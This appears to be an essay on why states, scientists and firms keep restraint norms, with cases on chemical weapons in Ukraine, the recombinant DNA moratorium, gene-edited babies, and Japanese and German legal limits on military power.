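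The OPCW (2024) reported in November 2024 that two laboratories had separately found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. In February 2025 it confirmed CS from three more incidents, without blaming either side, as The Moscow Times (2025) noted. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), published in June, describes its staff's careful investigation of a small drone that had crashed and burned near a border guards' dugout that February with two gas grenades. The team interviewed six people, checked the time stamps on photographs and phone messages, and traced who had held each of the seven samples. Two laboratories then found CS in the grenades, in the soil and plants beside them, and in traces on the drone. The report did not identify which side had sent the drone.

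Identifying the culprit would require a different procedure. According to Arms Control Today, the OPCW cannot formally take up an allegation of use until a member makes a specific, substantiated request, and Ukraine had asked only for technical assistance. In November 2026 Ukraine circulated its own report, counting more than 14,000 cases of Russian chemical munitions since 2022. In response, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop immediately and on the OPCW to identify the perpetrators, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). The 14,000 figure comes from one side in the war, and laboratories have tested samples from only a handful of incidents.

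The United States imposed sanctions in 2024 after concluding that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War that is worse than tear gas, according to the University of Navarra's *The use of Riot Control Agents*. Russia makes the same accusation against Ukraine, and *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026) reports its claims about two attacks in January and April 2026. The OPCW has not confirmed the chloropicrin allegations against either country.

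### What a denial is worth

Russia disputed the facts in the Ukrainian report. Its envoy said the document relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, as Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. Russia has also asked the OPCW to send experts to investigate Ukraine, under the same paragraph of the Convention that Ukraine had used, according to Sputnik's *莫斯科正在与禁化武组织积极开展合作以调查乌方使用有毒物质的情况* (2026).

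Russian officials could have argued that tear gas is milder than the shells that both armies fire every day. Germany made much the same argument about chlorine in 1915, as Senator Reed did about gas in general. The argument has some merit, but Russia prefers to deny everything, which suggests that it does not expect the argument to convince anyone. This is good evidence that the norm is recognized. Price adds that violators who conceal their use of a weapon help to mark it as aberrant.

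But a government can recognize a norm without internalizing it. In the inequality, a denial lowers p, the chance that others will establish who was responsible, and so reduces the expected penalty pS. Even a government with no internal cost C therefore has a reason to deny. Lowering p may also explain the choice of weapon. After 2013 Syria relied mostly on chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses and disperses quickly. A grenade of police tear gas dropped from a drone is harder to trace to an order from above than a sarin rocket is.

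Some evidence from inside Russia suggests that C is low. According to the University of Navarra's account, a battalion commander, Vladislav Vodolazsky, claimed in May 2023 that his side had dropped grenades with chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers. He evidently saw nothing shameful in this, so he either did not know the rule or did not care about it, even though Russia's diplomats know it and speak accordingly.

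### Violation without punishment

The lack of punishment encouraged Iraq. It first used mustard gas against soldiers, then nerve agents, and after five years without a serious penalty it gassed a town. It did not use chemical weapons in 1991 against the American-led coalition, which had protective suits and had threatened severe retaliation. This is what we would expect from a government restrained only by the threat of punishment.

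Other governments responded to chemical attacks both by arming themselves and by tightening the rules. Iran started a chemical weapons programme during its war with Iraq. But the attack on Halabja also gave new urgency to the long-running negotiations on the Convention, although Soviet willingness to accept inspections was probably just as important. Syria's attacks later led member states to give the OPCW the power to assign blame. The written rules became stricter after each series of violations, but the next violator broke them anyway. Still, no major army has gone back to training for gas attacks as an ordinary method of war.

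The ban seems to have weakened mostly at its margins. Since 2018, reported violations have mostly involved assassination, chlorine and tear gas, not large attacks with nerve agents. This may mean that the norm still prevents the worst attacks, or that governments are learning how much they can get away with. The war in Ukraine will be better evidence of which is true. If thousands of tear-gas attacks there bring only joint statements, other armies may conclude that they can ignore the Convention's ban on tear gas in war, which took the Vietnam War and a quarter of a century of argument to agree.

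### Whether the ban needs inspectors

For more than seventy years before 1997, the ban on using gas had no inspectors, yet most states obeyed it most of the time, partly because their enemies had gas too. The Chemical Weapons Convention replaced the threat of retaliation with inspections and collective pressure as its members destroyed their stocks. One therefore can't assume that the old restraint would return if inspections ended.

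Biological weapons provide the closest thing to a test of a ban without inspectors. A 1972 treaty bans making and possessing them but has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of employees. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Yet no state is known to have used such weapons on a battlefield since the treaty took effect, and the United States, which had given up its own in 1969, before the treaty existed, did not rebuild its arsenal.

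If inspections stopped, members of the chemical weapons ban would probably divide in the same way. Most never had chemical weapons and would not start making them just because inspectors no longer visited their fertilizer plants. Governments like Assad's cheated even while inspectors were in the country. Inspections matter most for the states in between, which would rather not have the weapons but would want them if a rival might have them. They also matter after an attack, because without samples, laboratory tests and interviews there would be no evidence to counter a denial.

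## Restraint among scientists and firms

Scientists and companies can also internalize rules, and some have restrained themselves before any government required it. In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments on genes, and their colleagues did. A later consensus against making gene-edited babies has been harder to maintain. One scientist broke it in 2018, and several companies have since set out to commercialize such editing.

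### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms, usually by putting a foreign gene into a bacterium, which copies the gene as it multiplies. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, contacted Berg and insisted that they stop (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Berg saw no real danger at first, but he could not be sure his staff were safe, and he called the experiment off.

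By 1974 recombinant DNA techniques had become much easier to use. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile research might never happen.

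The letter threatened no penalty. Many scientists protested, yet according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium. Others soon reinforced it. Peterson (2010) reports in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that one company enclosed a notice with its gene-cutting enzymes forbidding buyers to use them for the postponed experiments. Britain's Medical Research Council effectively banned the same work, the year after smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people.

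Scientists fully complied with the moratorium even though there was no penalty for breaking it. This is weaker evidence of a norm than it may seem, because the moratorium only had to last seven months, until a conference could meet. They also had selfish reasons to be careful, since they and their assistants would have been the first people infected, and some feared that governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless.

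The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Its 153 participants included 16 journalists and four lawyers, one of whom explained how scientists could be sued if an experiment harmed someone. Berg recalled that the participants reached agreement once they matched the precautions to the risk of each type of experiment, instead of trying to allow or forbid the research as a whole. They kept a ban on the most dangerous experiments. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, proposed breeding weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

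### Guidelines with money behind them

The voluntary agreement did not hold for long by itself. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American agency that paid for most of this research. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that by the spring of 1976 the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold" on scientists. The NIH issued formal guidelines that June. They set four levels of laboratory security, and the highest required airlocks and a shower on the way out.

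The sanction was the loss of research money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant genes into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. The NIH withheld $162,283 and attached conditions to his other grants. Cline thought this too harsh, but the Departmental Appeals Board upheld the decision in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982).

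Companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the guidelines. Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that most complied anyway. They may have been thinking of Congress, where members introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, though none passed.

Commercial pressure began during the moratorium. In November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique, naming Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer as inventors. Both had signed Berg's letter. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976 and joined a race to make human insulin in bacteria. Early in 1977 scientists at Boyer's university in San Francisco cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi writes that they kept working with the clones after discovering the mistake, though they later destroyed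 them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory found that among the young scientists there it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules", so they had evidently not internalized the rules that Boyer had helped to bring about.

The guidelines were strictest for natural genes from animals and people because these might carry unknown viruses. Genentech lawfully avoided the strictest rules by building an artificial insulin gene from chemicals. The guidelines thus led the company to a safer method, and by September 1978 it had bacteria making human insulin, before its competitors did.

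### Why the guidelines were relaxed

The NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and twice in 1980, and in 1981 it exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about four-fifths of all studies used. That year David Baltimore, another signatory of the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making the guidelines voluntary and abolishing all penalties. In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions that received NIH money.

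Either evidence or money could explain why the rules were relaxed. Yi argues that political pressure for deregulation and private ownership contributed. But within six months of the guidelines' appearance, Fredrickson thought they needed revision, because the molecular biologists who wrote them had hardly consulted experts on infection, who knew the laboratory strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. That was a year before Genentech announced its first cloned hormone. The scientific case therefore came first, although the prospect of profit gave more people a reason to argue for it.

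Baltimore's change of position was also consistent with the letter, which had asked for restraint only until the hazards were better understood. Its signatories seem to have internalized a duty not to expose other people to unknown risks, and this duty required less of them once the risks turned out to be small. The delay to the research was modest too. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH committee, estimates in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the whole episode set the research back by two or three years at most.

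### The consensus against gene-edited babies

Baltimore had asked the Asilomar participants not to discuss the genetic engineering of human beings. Forty years later, in December 2015, he chaired a summit on the subject organized by the American, British and Chinese scientific academies. CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, had made it fairly easy to edit the genes of a human embryo, and any child born from that embryo would pass the changes on. The summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it.

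The summit allowed laboratory research on embryos to continue. This was an easier line to draw than the one in 1974. *Trust in Science*, which compares the two cases, points out that recombinant DNA research is hard to separate from use because bacteria can escape and multiply. An edited embryo in a dish affects nobody unless a doctor transfers it to a womb.

The legal sanctions varied by country. Many European countries had banned heritable editing, and the US Congress had barred regulators from considering an application for it. China's health ministry had forbidden it in 2003, but its rules carried no criminal penalty. The consensus had also become less clear by 2017, when the American academies accepted in a report that trials might one day be justified for serious diseases.

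In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene called CCR5 so that they would resist HIV, which their father carried. The girls gained little from this, because fertility clinics can already prevent a father from passing on the virus. He argued that his work met the conditions scientists had set, and he had published ethical principles of his own. This suggests that he, like the governments that excused their use of gas, expected his audience to care about the norm, though he also seems to have expected praise.

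More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day. A provincial investigation found that he had forged an ethical approval and had acted for personal fame and profit. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting an edited embryo a separate crime, with up to seven years in prison.

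When He Jiankui created gene-edited babies, the protests by Chinese scientists were better evidence of an internalized norm than the foreign protests, because the Chinese scientists risked damaging the reputation of their own country's research. The state's motives are harder to judge, because officials had been promoting Chinese genetics and prosecuted He Jiankui only after the worldwide outcry.

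Less reassuringly, He had told several American scientists beforehand, including a Nobel laureate, about his plans or the pregnancy. Some objected privately, but none made the matter public. Baltimore said at the time that scientists had failed to regulate themselves. Many had evidently accepted a rule against editing babies but no duty to report someone who broke it.

### The companies

Since 2025 several American start-ups have openly worked towards heritable editing. Preventive, based in San Francisco, raised about $30 million, partly from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive said it would start with research and proceed only if editing proved safe. But the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the company had looked at countries with looser rules, including the United Arab Emirates. Another start-up, Manhattan Genomics,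 also hopes to prevent inherited disease.

The sanction that worked in the 1970s has little effect on these companies because most researchers then depended on NIH funding, whereas the start-ups are privately funded and can move abroad. But they still need skilled staff, fertility doctors and willing parents, so the medical profession's disapproval could slow them down.

Commercial interests are also divided. In May 2025 an industry association for gene and cell therapy joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. The association's members sell treatments that change cells in living patients, and a scandal over damaged babies could badly hurt their business.

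By the end of 2025 none of the start-ups had announced a pregnancy. This is a weak test of the norm so far, because they also had no method ready to use. Their founders mostly accept the 2015 condition about safety, but they are likely to set aside the other 2015 condition, that society should agree first.

### Valuable technologies that nobody pursued

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, looked for cases in which people had strong reasons to develop a technology but held back. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three studies by Korzekwa's colleague Jeffrey Heninger.

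Solar geoengineering would cool the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Heninger's study puts its possible benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and its cost at a thousandth of that, but scientists and activists have prevented most experiments. Safety rules have raised the cost of building nuclear power plants in the United States about tenfold, and Italy banned nuclear power altogether. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had been approved.

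Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when regulations reinforce them. A drug company that had defied medical ethics by infecting volunteers might not have survived. Regulators also tend towards caution, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Scientists have particular influence while a technology is young, but that influence also makes their norms fragile. In 2006 the climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper that broke the taboo on discussing geoengineering, and the number of papers on the subject then rose more than twentyfold in two years.

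*Paths Untaken*, a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, covers a wider range of cases. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. The United States also dropped plans to use radioactive dust as a weapon, and never built a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. Maas finds genuine concern about risk, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases. Often the causes were less admirable, as when Englishmen neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them, or when officials' conflicts of interest helped to end the French hovertrain project.

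Even so, Maas concludes that restraint has been more common than one would expect if states and firms simply followed their interests. People underestimate it because they rarely hear about weapons that were never built. Maas is cautious about applying this to AI, which offers profits at every stage of development and has no single owner who could cancel it.

### Whether these technologies were worth having

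People may have given up these technologies because they were impractical or unprofitable. In the inequality pS + C ≥ G, the gain G would then have been too small for a norm to be needed. Maas warns that observers often make this judgement in hindsight, assuming that an abandoned technology could never have worked. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show that any particular technology would have worked, and many on Maas's list were probably bad ideas. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were expensive as well as dangerous.

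The objection is also fairly strong for heritable editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so few need editing to have a healthy child. The objection fails for recombinant DNA, which created an industry, though scientists gave up only certain experiments, and only for a while.

The objection partly reverses cause and effect for nuclear power. American nuclear power is now often unprofitable, but restraint is part of the reason. Plants became cheaper as countries built more of them until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to push costs up. Engineers also had fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply, because fewer were under construction. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but nobody can show this without experiments.

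A more serious version of the objection is that those who held back might have gained little by going ahead. Korzekwa calls this the main reason to doubt the AI Impacts cases. A cooler planet would benefit billions of people, but nobody could charge them for it, and a vaccine maker would not necessarily have earned more by finishing a month sooner. Any one company may have stood to gain closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. Nuclear power is the best counterexample, because replacing coal could have saved tens of billions of dollars a year in the United States, and utilities would have kept some of that. However, that restraint came from licences and laws rather than the industry's own conscience.

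In none of these cases did purely voluntary restraint last for decades when there was a large private profit to be made. Geoengineering may soon test whether restraint lasts when a company expects to profit. In October 2025 Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up that hopes to sell sunlight-reflecting particles to governments, raised $60 million. It says it will release the particles only if a government asks, so its investors are betting that one eventually will.

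## How commitments are built into law, bureaucracies and military doctrine

The biologists' agreement at Asilomar began to weaken within about a year, and the National Institutes of Health preserved it by making research grants conditional on compliance. Similarly, governments that want a promise to outlast them write it into law, set up offices to apply it, and equip and train their armies on the assumption that it will be kept. This process, called institutionalization, makes the promise harder to reverse later.

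Promises most need to be built into law and other institutions when they are new. Berger points out that the people who strike a political compromise remember how arbitrary it was, and many hope to undo it at the first opportunity. If the compromise is in the constitution by then, winning an election may not be enough to undo it.

### Yoshida's formal rule

*Entrenching the Yoshida Defense Doctrine* (Chai, 1997) identifies three techniques that Shigeru Yoshida and his successors used to keep Japan lightly armed: formal rules that were hard to change, informal limits that both sides could recognize, and public persuasion.

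The main formal rule was Article 9. Americans had drafted it, but Yoshida kept it when he might well have been able to remove it. In a *Yomiuri* poll of February 1952, 47 per cent of respondents wanted to revise the constitution and 18 per cent did not, and the two main conservative parties together held two-thirds of the lower house. Yoshida instead created armed forces under the existing text. The United States wanted at least 325,000 ground troops, over three times what it got, and Yoshida told a colleague that Article 9 gave Japan "the perfect reason" to refuse. He disliked the old army and feared the cost of a new one, but he was not a pacifist. His successor, Ichirō Hatoyama, wanted revision but could not reach two-thirds without Yoshida's faction.

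The article then shaped the forces themselves. The government bought F-4 fighters and removed their bomb sights so that they could not easily attack other countries. Planners organized the Self-Defense Forces (SDF) to repel small attacks and rely on American help against large ones. Japan would have had to abandon part of this investment and reorganize the alliance to build a force that could fight abroad. Chai thinks this is why American defence officials seemed more content with Japan's forces than American politicians were.

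### The one per cent ceiling

In 1976 Prime Minister Takeo Miki's cabinet decided to keep defence spending within 1 per cent of national product. No law set the limit, and there was no penalty for exceeding it. Chai explains its influence with Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, which Schelling also used to explain nuclear restraint. When many outcomes are possible and everyone wants to avoid a fight, people tend to settle on one that stands out. There was no military reason to stop at exactly 1 per cent, but everyone could see when the government exceeded it, and the opposition treated any breach as the first step towards full rearmament.

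Yasuhiro Nakasone, prime minister from 1982, seemed unlikely to defend this limit, since he had once written a "Constitutional Revision Song". In 1985 his cabinet planned to spend 0.997 per cent, knowing that the usual pay rise for soldiers would probably push the total over the limit later in the year. The opposition could have prevented this only by voting against a pay rise for ordinary public employees. But when Nakasone announced that he would abolish the limit openly, three opposition parties threatened to boycott the Diet, and three factions of his own party threatened to abstain in any vote of no confidence. He backed down, and spending quietly exceeded the limit the next year. *Japan Targets 2% Defense Spending* reports that his government did abolish the limit in 1987, but that it remained a powerful unspoken constraint until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

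The ceiling always depended partly on what Japan counted as military spending. Japan left out military pensions, which NATO countries include and which came to as much as 0.6 per cent of national product around 1980. Chai suggested that a government could weaken the ceiling simply by counting them.

Since 2022 Japan has had a target of spending 2 per cent of GDP on defence, and generous counting has helped governments to reach it. They include the coast guard and other related spending, and they compare the total with GDP in fiscal 2022. On that basis the original budget for fiscal 2025 came to 1.8 per cent, but it was only 1.6 per cent of that year's projected GDP. Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP calls for defense spending hike* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Takaichi met the target in fiscal 2025, two years early. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which uses its own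 definition, put Japan's military spending in 2025 at 1.4 per cent of GDP, according to *Japan's Military Spending Reaches Over ¥9 Trillion in 2025*.

The new number is also a focal point, because NATO members had already committed to it, but it has raised spending. *Takaichi Administration Eyes 5-Year Defense Budget of 70 T. Yen* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the government was considering up to 70 trillion yen for the five years from fiscal 2027, compared with 43 trillion in the current plan.

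### An army that rescues people

Yoshida's third technique was to present the SDF as a rescue service rather than an army. He gave it well-publicized work after floods, typhoons and fires, and his successors continued this. In a 1993 survey, 73 per cent of Japanese thought the main benefit of the SDF had been disaster relief, and 7 per cent thought national security. Chai explains this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with what they have done. Many Japanese had accepted an army they did not want, and thinking of it as a rescue service eased that discomfort.

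The surveys fit this explanation less well than Chai suggests. In 1969, 71 per cent of respondents already named disaster relief, yet support for higher military spending fell from 24 per cent that year to 6 per cent in 1993. An image that hardly changed cannot by itself explain that fall. The image may even have helped advocates of a stronger military in the long run, since support for the SDF and the American alliance together rose from 41 to 69 per cent over the same years.

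### The office that interpreted Article 9

Someone has to decide what a formal rule means, and Japan's Supreme Court largely declined to do this for Article 9. In 1959 it left security questions to the politicians unless a measure was clearly unconstitutional, and the courts later made it hard for citizens to bring such cases. Wakefield's *Abe's Law* argues that this made the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, an office of government lawyers, the body whose interpretation mattered. The legal scholar Kazuo Fukuda calls it the constitution's supreme interpreter in practice.

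The Bureau dates from 1885. It examines government bills before they reach the Diet and answers members' legal questions on the cabinet's behalf. It is also supposed to keep the official reading of the law consistent from one government to the next (Yamamoto 2017, *Interpretation of the Pacifist Article of the Constitution*).

Some of its readings of the constitution were permissive. In 1952 it held that the police reserve, which had tanks and heavy artillery, was not "war potential" because it could not take part in a modern war, according to Samuels (2004) in *Constitutional Revision in Japan*. In 1978 it said that the constitution did not rule out nuclear weapons. It was much stricter about collective self-defence, and until the 1980s its reading barred the SDF from helping an American warship attacked while defending Japan. Samuels thinks politicians found it convenient to leave such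 questions to lawyers.

The Bureau's power over the cabinet rested on custom. Its opinions were not binding (The Japan Times, *Legislation bureau chief Abe's window to collective defense*, 2013), but Yamamoto writes that governments had always followed them. In 1983 its director told the Diet that Japan would have to amend the constitution before it could exercise collective self-defence. Shinzō Abe could not count on winning a referendum, so in August 2013 he replaced the director. The deputy should have been promoted, by a custom dating from 1946, but Abe chose Ichirō Komatsu, the ambassador to France, who had never worked at the Bureau and publicly disagreed with it. The outgoing director went to the Supreme Court (The Japan Times, *For no war Article 9 any reinterpretation will do*, 2013).

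Komatsu said that the Bureau, as part of the cabinet, must "do what it can to follow the prime minister's policy". He fell ill and resigned in May 2014. His deputy succeeded him and accepted the new reading, which the cabinet announced on 1 July. Yamamoto suspects that Abe would have found another outsider if the deputy had refused. Several former directors protested publicly but no longer had any say.

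The old interpretation still shaped the new one. The cabinet claimed to be following the "basic logic" of its predecessors, and it kept their conditions that Japan use force only when no other means were available and keep it to a minimum. *Japan's strategic trajectory and collective self defence* calls the remaining domestic constraints "hollow" and says Japan has become more likely to fight alongside the United States. That may prove true in a crisis over Taiwan, but Japan did not use its new right in the first twelve years.

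### German law and the vote in parliament

Germany's constitution bans preparing a war of aggression and requires parliament to make this a crime. According to the translation published by Legislationline, it also bars anyone from making, transporting or selling weapons of war without the federal government's permission. The ban on aggression has had little direct effect, since governments rarely describe their own wars as aggressive, and federal prosecutors declined to open a case over the Kosovo war.

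The *War Weapons Control Act* of 1961 turned Adenauer's 1954 promise into rules for companies. Its *War Weapons List* has a separate part for the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that Germany "undertakes not to manufacture", with the same exemption for civilian uses as in 1954. The early version had gaps, and West German companies helped to equip Iraq's chemical weapons plants. In 1989 it emerged that another West German company had helped Libya to build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. In 1990 parliament added explicit bans and prison terms, which also apply to Germans who work on such weapons abroad.

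The act gives the government more freedom over ordinary arms. According to the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action's *War weapons control*, nobody has a right to a licence, and officials must refuse one if the weapons might be used to disturb the peace. But refusing arms to a country defending itself was only a policy, not a legal requirement, so Germany could drop it over a weekend in 2022.

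Judges created the strictest control. After the German government approved missions in Bosnia and Somalia in 1993, the Social Democrats went to court, as did the Free Democrats, who were in the governing coalition. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994) allowed the armed forces to serve abroad within systems of collective security, but only if parliament agreed, normally in advance. The judges inferred this condition from the constitution, which does not spell it out. A law adopted in late 2004 set out the procedure, according to the Bundestag's *The influence of the Defence Committee on international missions of the Bundeswehr*. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) added that the government must seek parliament's approval whenever it has concrete reason to expect that soldiers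 will become involved in fighting, and that courts can fully review its assessment.

The 1994 decision made missions abroad easier by removing the legal doubt about them, but it also forced governments to defend each one in public. Parliament did not refuse any request in the first two decades. Either the vote is a formality, or governments do not request missions they expect parliament to reject. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In November 2001 Chancellor Schröder had to combine the vote on sending troops to Afghanistan with a vote of confidence in himself, and he won with 336 votes, two more than he needed.

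Abe needed only one appointment and some time to change the reading of Article 9 of Japan's constitution. A German chancellor could not easily change the reading of Germany's constitution this way, because each constitutional judge needs a two-thirds majority in one of the two chambers of parliament and serves a single twelve-year term.

### Citizens in uniform

West Germany also tried to teach its soldiers restraint. When it rearmed in the 1950s, reformers led by Wolf von Baudissin, a former Wehrmacht officer, designed a system of training called *Innere Führung*, roughly "inner leadership". Soldiers learn the legal and political reasons for their service and keep their constitutional rights as citizens, though the law can restrict some of those rights while they serve. The German Bundestag's *The principles of Innere Führung* describes one aim as keeping the army from becoming a "state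 within a state", which many Germans thought the army of the 1920s had been. Soldiers may complain directly to a parliamentary commissioner, and they must disobey an order that would make them commit a crime.

In 2003 a German major, Florian Pfaff, refused to work on military software because he thought it might support the invasion of Iraq. A military disciplinary court demoted him to captain in 2004, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned that judgment the next year on grounds of conscience.

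It is harder to tell how many soldiers absorb these principles. In 2020 the defence minister disbanded a company of the army's special forces because of right-wing extremism, although all its members had had the training. Pfaff's case is evidence that the system protects a soldier who already has scruples, but not that it instils scruples in soldiers.

### How treaties enter domestic law

In the 1990s, Harold Koh, a legal scholar at Yale, gave an influential account of how an international rule becomes a domestic one. A campaign group, a legislator or another government challenges something a state has done. The dispute forces a court, parliament or ministry to interpret the rule. If the interpretation enters a statute, a judgment or an official procedure, civil servants apply it without reopening the argument, and the next challenger can cite it. Koh thinks repeating this process gradually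 changes what a government sees as its interests.

One of Koh's examples is the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading that would have allowed it to test defences in space. Senators and some of the treaty's negotiators objected, and Congress refused to fund tests that broke the traditional reading. The Clinton administration formally restored that reading in 1993. But American institutions, which had protected the treaty's meaning for sixteen years, could not stop President George W. Bush from openly rejecting the treaty itself. In December 2001 he gave the six months' notice it required for withdrawal.

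A ban written into domestic law can remain in force after a country leaves the treaty behind it. Germany's 1983 act on biological weapons copies the Biological Weapons Convention's main ban word for word, according to the United Nations' *German Legislation Related to UNSC Resolution 1540* (2010), and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires all its members to pass criminal laws against what it bans. If a government left either treaty, companies that made the banned weapons would still be breaking domestic law until parliament repealed it.

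### What armies plan for

Jeffrey Legro compared restraints on three practices in the Second World War: sinking merchant ships without warning, bombing civilians and using gas. Only the restraint on gas survived, so the strength of the international rule was not decisive. The rule protecting merchant ships was the strongest. It was the most precise of the three, and Germany had accepted it as recently as 1936. Yet a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia*, against Hitler's orders, on the day Britain declared war, and Germany soon abandoned the rule. The rules on air warfare that jurists drafted at The Hague in 1923 had never taken effect, and the bombing of cities escalated in 1940.

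Legro's explanation is that each armed service had its own idea of how to win a war. Germany's submarine commanders had prepared to cut off Britain's supplies and pressed for permission to do it. British admirals still thought mainly about battleships and had planned much less for raiding trade with submarines. The Royal Air Force had believed since the 1920s in bombing the enemy's homeland. But the British and German armies regarded gas as a nuisance that did not suit the way they wanted to fight. These preferences mattered a great deal because political leaders in a hurry tend to choose from the plans their officers have already made.

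One objection, based on Price and Tannenwald's account of gas, is that the norm may have created the military culture. If so, the ban took effect at least partly through that culture. The objection does not undermine Legro's finding about submarines, which shows that even a clear treaty does little to restrain a service that is training to do what the treaty forbids.

Leaders can also overrule their officers. In June 1940 the head of the British army proposed spraying mustard gas on any German troops who landed on British beaches. Members of his staff objected. Churchill liked the idea and ordered preparations, but the Germans never landed.

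### Two biological weapons programmes

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and restrict its research to defence. The following February he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things make. His reasons were mostly practical. The country could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and poorer states might learn from its research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

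The government then dismantled the programme. The army destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973, and part of its laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland became a cancer research centre. Scientists found other work, so anyone who wanted to revive the programme would have had to recruit staff and build facilities again. A 1989 act made producing biological weapons a federal crime.

In 1975 a Senate committee heard that the CIA still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people. A chemist at the agency had kept it despite the president's order because it had been so difficult to produce. One employee's disagreement was enough to defeat the policy for five years, until the agency's director found out and the Senate held public hearings.

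The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972. About a year later its leaders secretly approved a new organization, Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug company but used modern genetics to develop biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, and the country had no independent court, parliament or newspaper to investigate. Koh's process could not start there because nobody inside the country could safely challenge the government. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989.

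By then the programme was sustaining itself. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that in 1990 he drafted a decree for Mikhail Gorbachev to end its weapons work, and that his superior had a paragraph added to keep the factories ready to resume it. Alibek had always assumed the Americans were cheating too, but he changed his mind after touring their old sites in December 1991. He emigrated the following year. His account makes him look good, but Yeltsin's admission in 1992 confirmed that the programme had existed.

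Nixon closed the American programme openly and before the treaty existed, which left no large organization with an interest in continuing. The Soviet leaders created such an organization after they had signed. This difference explains the contrast between the two countries better than moral conviction does, since Nixon gave up weapons he considered nearly useless.

### What institutions can do without belief

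Domestic institutions can replace much of what foreign enforcers do. In the inequality pS + C ≥ G, a parliament that must approve deployments raises p, the chance of detection. Prison terms and lost confidence votes raise the penalty S. An army without bombers or a laboratory without staff lowers G, the gain from breaking a rule, because the government must first spend years preparing. None of this requires the leader to have any internal reluctance C. Prime Minister Nakasone thought Japan's one per cent ceiling on defence spending was foolish, but he could not abolish it in 1985.

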